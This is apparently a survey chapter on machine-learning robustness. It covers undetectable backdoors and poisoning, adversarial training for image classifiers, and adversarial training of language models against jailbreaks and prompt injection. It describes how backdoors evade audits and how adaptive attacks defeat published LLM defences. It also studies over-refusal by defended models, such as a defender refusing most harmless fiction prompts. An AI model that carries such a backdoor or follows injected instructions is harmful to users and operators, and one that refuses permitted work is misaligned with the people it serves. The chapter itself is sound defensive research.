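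### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

These methods fail for practical reasons that better engineering might overcome. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond any test that runs in a reasonable time. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$,

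$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n).$$

The right-hand side shrinks extremely fast as the length $n$ of the attacker's secret key grows, so the test flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones.

Their first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the auditor can only send the model inputs and cannot see its parameters. The attacker adds a hidden component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the model's decision if it finds one. In a model that approves loans, the signature could be in tiny changes to the applicant's details. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the auditor would have to forge a signature, and the security of digital signatures depends on the assumption that nobody can do that efficiently.

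Their second result holds even if the auditor has all the parameters and the training data. It covers a simpler kind of model, in which training starts from a large set of randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the standard training procedure on the correct data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random features so that they contain a backdoor. Telling these features from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The researchers proved a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

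So a bank that buys a model from an untrusted company can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone. But the theorems apply to an attacker who builds the model or controls its random numbers, not to someone who posts poisoned text on the web. The second result also doesn't cover today's large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that methods such as spectral signatures could probably detect backdoors planted by data poisoning.

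Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a more precise limit on poisoning, which applies when the model learns the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger only from labelled training examples. If the model can learn the rule from 10,000 examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can train another model to learn it too. If the rule is as hard to learn as a cryptographic key, the poisoned model can't learn it either, so the backdoor doesn't work.

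Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. With a cryptographic rule, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) shows that no probe can recognise new triggers if the rule behind them is cryptographically complex. Kaneko's result also limits where that argument applies, because an attacker who only supplies labelled examples can't install such a rule, though one who edits the parameters directly might.

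The proof doesn't show how a defender can get examples of triggers, which is the main problem for all the work in this section. Kaneko used an existing search method to suggest likely triggers and checked how the backdoored model responded to them. This gave the defender good enough examples when a trigger consisted of up to eight separate strings, but usually failed with ten. The search was easier than a real audit because it targeted the attacker's exact output.

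### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Even if no test can find a backdoor, the buyer may be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the buyer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the seller had followed the agreed procedure. That would stop their second attack, but it takes much more computation and doesn't suit a buyer who relies on the seller's expertise to design the training. They also considered adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes the attacker relies on, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it.

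Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare a better approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. It comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ that adds and subtracts is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, choose a random number $u$ and calculate

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

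The two uses of $u$ cancel out, so the result is $x+y$ if all three calculations are correct. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea can protect a model. The defender combines the model's answers to several random inputs, which are very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, and never relies on its answer to the suspicious input. The researchers proved that this works if the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the model's parameters or assume that its supplier is honest.

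The defence depends on knowing how the correct answers to different inputs are related. The relationship is clear when the answers are numbers that follow a formula, but nobody knows how to replace a request for a computer program with several random requests and combine the replies into the program the user wanted.

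## Adversarial training on altered images

A classifier with no backdoor can still misclassify a picture that someone has altered slightly. Researchers have studied adversarial training against such alterations most closely on small photographs, because with these they can define exactly which changes an attacker may make.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may move each input by 0.03 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others. Each move adds only 0.0003 to the total, but all of them push the same way, so the total rises by

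$$1{,}000\times0.01\times0.03=0.3.$$

That changes the label of an image with a score of −0.2 to "cat". Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.01.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation and pointed out that the shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. To attack a neural network, they used the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Their attack moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

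$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

One network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits altered in this way. After training on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, the same kind of network misread 17.9%. Training with random noise hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two tests.

The linear example doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks behave less linearly in the direction of this attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the explanation.

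### Training on the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of adversarial training as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss over all images. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people rarely notice.

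Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps.

1. Start from a training image and shift its pixel values at random within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted range. A value that was originally 100 may lie between 92 and 108, so a step to 109 becomes 108.
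4. Repeat the second and third steps until the image has taken seven steps.
5. Update the model so that it gives the altered image's correct label a higher probability.

The software attacks the current version of the model each time, so the altered images change as the model learns. The loop depends on changing pixels gradually, which isn't possible with words, so language models need different methods.

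The table shows how well the trained network classified CIFAR-10 images. The attacker knew all its parameters.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| Seven-step attack | 50.0% |
| 20-step attack | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same type of network reached 95.2% on ordinary images. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about eight points, and the adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half of the images under the strongest attack. It did better against an attacker without access to its parameters, classifying 64.2% of images correctly when the researchers altered them using a separately trained copy.

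The results of adversarial training depend on the strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network. Networks trained only on large one-step changes learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD, and some small networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label.

If a model had a low loss for every permitted change, no permitted attack could fool it. But the harmful change that PGD finds may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always reached similar losses. This is good evidence that attacks of this type rarely find anything much worse, but it doesn't prove that no worse change exists.

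### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Some images are wrong even without an attack, and others are right but so close to the boundary between two labels that a small change pushes them across. Their method, TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe, has a separate term for each part:

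$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the correct label on the ordinary image. The second penalises the model if its answer changes when the image is altered, whether or not the original answer was right. The developer chooses $\beta$ to set how much weight stability gets. The table shows the effect on one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

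| $\beta$ | Ordinary images | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only about six more points under attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by another five.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that some trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, points lie on a line and the correct label alternates in narrow stripes. A perfect classifier gets every point right, but an attacker who can move a point by the width of a stripe can always push it into one with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, and no attack can lower that. Photographs of cats and lorries aren't interleaved like this, so the example doesn't show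 how large the trade-off has to be on real images.

### Robust overfitting

On a larger network, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Much of that advantage came from stopping training earlier. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that if adversarial training continues too long, models get worse at resisting attacks on new images even as they keep improving on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. Longer training rarely harms ordinary image classifiers in this way, so developers usually train them for as long as they can.

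| Dataset | Best accuracy under attack during training | Accuracy under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 finer categories) | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories, larger photographs) | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Plain PGD training matched the published TRADES result when it was stopped at its best point. Rice and colleagues sometimes chose that point using scores on the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. A developer should use a separate set of images to choose it. Used alone, none of the other remedies they tried was clearly better than stopping early, except that extra unlabelled images sometimes helped.

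### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attack like PGD fails if the gradient gives it no useful direction, and a defence can cause that without making the model any more stable. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the classifier. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. A slightly larger change that crosses a rounding threshold can still fool the classifier.

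*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. For defences with steps such as rounding, the attacks ran the real defence forwards but calculated the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. For defences that change the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random versions. The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Used on their own, five of the defences kept no more than 5% accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47%.

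Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that can't use the gradient work better than those that can.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.
- Some accuracy survives even when the attacker may change every pixel completely.

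The last sign always means the test is bad, because an attacker with that much freedom could replace every picture with a plain grey square. But a defence that shows none of these signs may still be unsound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network.

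### AutoAttack and RobustBench

After these failures, researchers wanted a standard test that didn't depend on how well a defence's designers had attacked it. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two improved versions of PGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which changes the image by random search. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so hiding gradients doesn't protect a model against it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks.

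Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack. The attack lowered almost all of the originally published scores, according to *RobustBench*, and many by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to the standard test.

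*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 adversarially trained models on four of the leaderboard's tracks. The table lists the top models in July 2026 on the three tracks that limit the change to each pixel value. The last column shows the highest accuracy of any ordinary classifier in the comparison.

| Dataset | Largest change per value (of 255) | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best ordinary classifier |
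|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Part of the accuracy gap on ordinary images exists because the best ordinary classifiers use different network designs than robust models. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points.

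A gap of 8.5 points means 85,000 extra mistakes for every million ordinary photographs. A company would accept that only if attacks on its classifier were likely or very damaging.

All three top entries use MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a step that developers add after adversarial training. It measures how much the numbers inside a trained network usually vary, then replaces any number close to its average with that average, which blocks many small disturbances. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images.

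That gain calls for caution because the output is constant inside the blocked range, which makes the gradient zero there, as in the rounding example. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. They report that it also helped against attacks that don't use gradients, and that their own adaptive attack lowered the scores only slightly. It would be more reassuring if somebody outside the team had tried to break it. Even if none of the gain were real, the underlying CIFAR-10 model would still score 73.71%.

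### What more data and computing can buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues developed that underlying model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). A strong 2019 model, still available from RobustBench, has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 14-point improvement since then came largely from bigger networks and far more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so the developers used an image generator to make hundreds of millions more, and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

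More data helps because adversarially trained models resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. One leading model tested by Amini and colleagues was 93% accurate under a PGD attack on its training images but only 74% accurate on new ones.

Each image needs its own attack, so this approach takes much more computation than ordinary training. With the usual ten attack steps, a training update takes about nine times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and estimated from the results that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling. Getting close to that with 2024 methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

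They then checked whether people could do better. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the top model. The team judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. Without these invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49%. If people are right about all the images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full benchmark would also be about 90%. That figure is rough, because it rests on only three people, all from the research team, but it suggests that scoring 100% on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

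Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024. That may mean progress has slowed, or only that developers have stopped submitting models.

### Kinds of change absent from training

An adversarially trained model may not have learned to recognise manipulation in general, and so may fail on alterations it didn't meet in training. Mądry and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit model by increasing the size of the changes to the images. The model performed well up to the limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

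Resistance carries over to some other kinds of change. The same digit model also withstood fairly large changes measured by $\ell_2$ size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. This measure allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image changes little. But Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds of change.

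These results suggest that the model learns to give stable answers within roughly the range of changes it trained on. An attacker who is allowed to change a few pixels to any colour can go well outside that range. Changing a single pixel from black to white has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7, while the usual limit in $\ell_2$ training is 0.5.

Even within that range, a model may be less resistant than it seems. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 models that had trained on few-pixel changes. The models kept 75–84% accuracy under the gradient attack used in their training, but only 35–61% under a random search that made the same kind of change. Adversarial training itself had made the gradient misleading. Athalye and colleagues listed a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient attack as one of the warning signs of this problem.

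### Randomised smoothing

A model that withstands every attack in a test suite may still fail against a new one. Certified defences prove that no change to an input, up to a certain size, can alter the model's answer. Rice and colleagues mention several kinds, not all of which work on large networks. Randomised smoothing does, because it needs only the classifier's answers.

The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and classifies each copy. The most common label is the answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the classifier gives this label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

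$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For example, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=97.7\%$, it is 2 and the guaranteed size is 0.5. As with the voting classifiers of Levine and Feizi, a larger majority gives a stronger guarantee.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified against alterations up to a size of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 67%, while a normal network of the same type reaches about 76%. More noise extends the guarantee to larger alterations but makes the images harder to classify. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image, which is far too slow for a car or a busy website. Because the software estimates $p$ from a sample, a certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer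 sets in advance.

Smoothing's guaranteed range is also small. An $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by about a third of one brightness level. The ImageNet track of RobustBench allows changes of up to four levels in every value, an $\ell_2$ size of about 6. Adversarial training therefore offers resistance to much larger changes than smoothing's guarantee covers, but that resistance is unproven.

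### Stickers and paper ballots

RobustBench scores come from image files, in which an attacker can set every pixel precisely. Adversarial examples can also work through a camera, even though it adds blur, shadows and changing angles. Some researchers expected these changes to disrupt the examples until an experiment in 2017 showed otherwise, according to Rice and colleagues. The following year, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier, which had no backdoor, classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. They had trained the classifier themselves, so the result doesn't show how often a commercial car would make the same mistake.

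Most adversarial training uses faint changes to an image, but a sticker changes a small part of the image a lot. A good score on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence that a model would correctly read a sign with a sticker on it. A developer who expects stickers should train and test the model on images of them taken from different distances and angles.

Hidden gradients can also mislead people who test systems for practical use. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers for marks on voting papers. One classifier kept 16% accuracy under a standard attack that could change every pixel completely. The correct figure was zero, so the result could have led an election official to think the classifier had some resistance. The researchers had to refine another attack before they could measure how weak the classifiers were.

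## Training language models to resist manipulated requests

Software can find an attack on an image classifier by changing pixel values along a gradient, within a fixed limit, and then checking whether the classifier mislabels the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that each part of this procedure is harder when the attack is an attempt to talk a chatbot into helping with a crime.

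### What changes when the input is text

Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so following a gradient usually leads to a point between words that nobody could type. Rando and colleagues describe automatic search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that people still find more effective attacks than software does. Developers therefore have no equivalent of PGD that can generate strong attacks with little computation during training.

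The limit on pixel changes also has no obvious counterpart for language models. It ensures that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so "cat" remains the right answer. But instructions for a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker may write anything at any length. Some researchers think this makes the problem easier, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

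Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which people checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had scored as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). Some attacks make thousands of attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this collection, did only slightly better than chance on average. They would probably do better on a typical set of answers, because the audit left out the many plain refusals that the first judge had scored correctly.

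These mistakes can change which model looks safest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from five developers and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success.

### Attacks written by people

The simplest way to get realistic attacks is to pay people to write them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, a classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt.

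The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, another language model paraphrased these, and the contractors wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They replaced some of the original examples with the new ones, so that a larger dataset couldn't explain any improvement.

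| Contractors' method | Time to fool the original classifier | Time to fool the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed, but didn't stop the attacks. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant, with injuries that were implied rather than described. But the researchers found more blatant failures when they attacked the classifier themselves, so the contractors' attempts weren't a reliable guide to the worst case. Ordinary testing wouldn't have shown the improvement, because the original and final classifiers each overlooked two of 2,447 injuries in normal stories.

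Labour is the main cost. The tool-assisted round produced about 3,000 training examples with real injuries, which would take roughly 650 to 1,300 hours at the speeds in the table.

The final classifier also blocked about 25% of harmless continuations. This did little damage, because the story model could write another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Excess refusals matter much more for a chatbot, because it can't choose a different question to answer.

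### Attacks found by software

Software can generate far more attacks than contractors can, but searching for new ones at every training step takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore often collect successful attack prompts in advance and train the model to refuse them. The model may then remain vulnerable to other prompts, much as image classifiers trained on one-step attacks failed against PGD, a multi-step attack.

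To get more varied attacks, *CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests without templates. It then trains a defender model on the rewrites. This defender resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on prompts from an older automatic method.

It also refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or had the form of a game or story. Asking how to kill a frozen program is an example of such figurative language. Compliance with factual prompts was higher, at over 60%. *CHASE* defends the refusals on the grounds that jailbreaks are most often disguised as fiction or role-play. That might be reasonable for a bank's customer-service bot, but a general assistant is much less useful if it refuses most harmless requests involving fiction.

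### Disturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. These numbers can change gradually, so a developer can attack them with gradients, as with pixels. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describes a method called CAT that does this. For a harmful request with embeddings $e(x)$, the software finds a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes compliance more likely, then trains the model to respond safely anyway. A second term keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary data:

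$$L=L_{\text{safe}}\big(e(x)+\delta\big)+L_{\text{useful}}$$

Finding such a disturbance takes orders of magnitude less computation than finding a text prompt. In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the training substantially improved resistance to three kinds of text attack. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because the disturbed embeddings usually match no real words, so people couldn't type them.

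*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified model, it proves an upper bound on the error under text attacks that falls as the embedding disturbances used in training grow. The proof doesn't cover full-sized language models. A later method, MixAT, adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks at a similar running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). The same paper proposes WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacks the model handles worst.

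### Activation consistency training

Developers can also train the activations deeper inside the model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start from the fact that a model often refuses a harmful request in plain words but accepts the same request in disguise. Their method trains the model to process the disguised version as the original model processed the plain one. It minimises

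$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\theta}(\text{disguised})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{original}}(\text{plain})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The two prompts may have no words in common, so the comparison covers only the roughly six tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. These are the same for every prompt. To limit side effects, the training also includes harmless prompts, with the original model's activations on the same prompts as the target.

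Shah and colleagues needed only about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests and 100 harmless prompts to apply the method to each model. They compared it with output consistency training, which teaches the model to reproduce its original answer to the plain request and all the reasoning before it.

The researchers trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning for each defended model, giving it about 1,800 practice attempts. The attacker then had 40 attempts at each test request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after activation training.

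| Model | Broken, no defence | Broken, output training | Broken, activation training | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9 → 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6 → 66.9 |

These results are much better than most defences achieve against an adaptive attacker. One reason may be that the model settles on a refusal before it starts to reason. When the researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with text arguing for compliance, the models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training complied.

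The loss of up to eight points on MMLU is considerable, though, and output training lowered scores by no more than 2.4 points. MMLU also contains few questions that an overcautious model would refuse, so it barely measures excess refusals. The attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters that could only send prompts and read the replies. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the target model's parameters might still succeed. The method was also much weaker against prompt injection, where adaptive attacks succeeded in 37% of test cases on the most resistant model and in nearly all of them on Gemma.

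### Training attacker and defender together

A fixed attacker becomes less useful as the defender improves, and a fixed defender lets the attacker settle into a few tricks that work. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model in both roles at once. The model rewrites a request as the attacker to disguise its nature, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate judge model scores the exchange, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains.

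Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless, and the attacker tried to make these look suspicious. This was meant to discourage the defender from refusing too often. The table shows the defender's reward if harmlessness and correct refusal each count for one point.

| Request | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 |
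| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

Even so, these rewards favour caution. Suppose a request has a probability $q$ of being harmful, and answering a harmful request always produces a harmful answer. Refusing then earns $2q$ on average and answering earns $2-4q$, so refusing earns more whenever $q$ is above one third. A defender that maximises this reward will refuse some requests that are probably harmless.

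The results fit this calculation. Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed and tested it on disguised requests.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Official Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Defender trained on fixed attacks | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Attacker and defender trained together | 24.0% | 80.6% |
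| Trained together, without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

Each successive model in the table gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless requests. The third and fourth models were also trained on ordinary conversations to protect the quality of their answers. Liu and colleagues report no substantial loss of general capability, and scores on knowledge tests stayed about the same. But the jointly trained model followed precise instructions on only 59.2% of prompts, down from 73.8%.

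They also proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a refusal earns the defender a reward of zero. At equilibrium, the defender must earn at least zero on average, since otherwise it could do better by always refusing. If its answer to any prompt earned less than zero, the attacker would gain by always using that prompt. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge approves the answer.

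### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested how well 12 published defences hold up when the attacker can adapt. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Only two of the defences were against jailbreaks, and the rest were against prompt injection.

Three of the 12 worked by training the model:

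- Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert its activations when it processes harmful content. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests.
- MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a benchmark for agents, and adaptive attacks raised this to 96%.
- StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data. Nasr and colleagues broke it as well, and concluded that such defences offer no meaningful security against adaptive attacks.

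All three train on examples prepared in advance. None searches for new attacks on the current model during training, which made adversarial training work for images. The study is therefore strong evidence against training on fixed examples, but it didn't test embedding attacks or joint training of attacker and defender.

The other nine defences add something to the prompt, filter the input or run a hidden check. The table covers seven of them, all protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same agent benchmark. The fixed-attack figures are the study's own measurements.

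| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. The researchers bypassed the remaining two defences: RPO, a prompt-based jailbreak defence, and Data Sentinel, a hidden check whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Against Data Sentinel, the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

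### How much help the attackers had

The automatic search arguably had resources that few real attackers have. It could make up to 800 queries per test case, used a strong language model to propose each new attempt, and had access to the defended system's responses. When attacking filters, it also received the filter's confidence score.

Most successful attacks, however, needed far fewer queries than the limit allowed. Half of those that worked against MetaSecAlign took 37 queries or fewer. Even without any information about the defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON, compared with 95% with full details.

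Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. In the 29 test cases that both people and software attempted, at least one person succeeded in each case, while the software succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because up to several hundred of them worked on each case.

Individual attempts failed far more often. Between 0.2% and 1.4% of contest entries succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the challenge and the defence. An attacker who keeps trying still has a good chance of success, but providers can make repeated attempts harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that commercial services often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful requests, which would interrupt an attack that needs hundreds of queries.

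GPT-5 Mini also held up better than the other models against the automatic search, which succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome this resistance too. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any progress on security in the worst case. The difference matters most when one successful attack is enough to do serious damage, as with instructions for a weapon.

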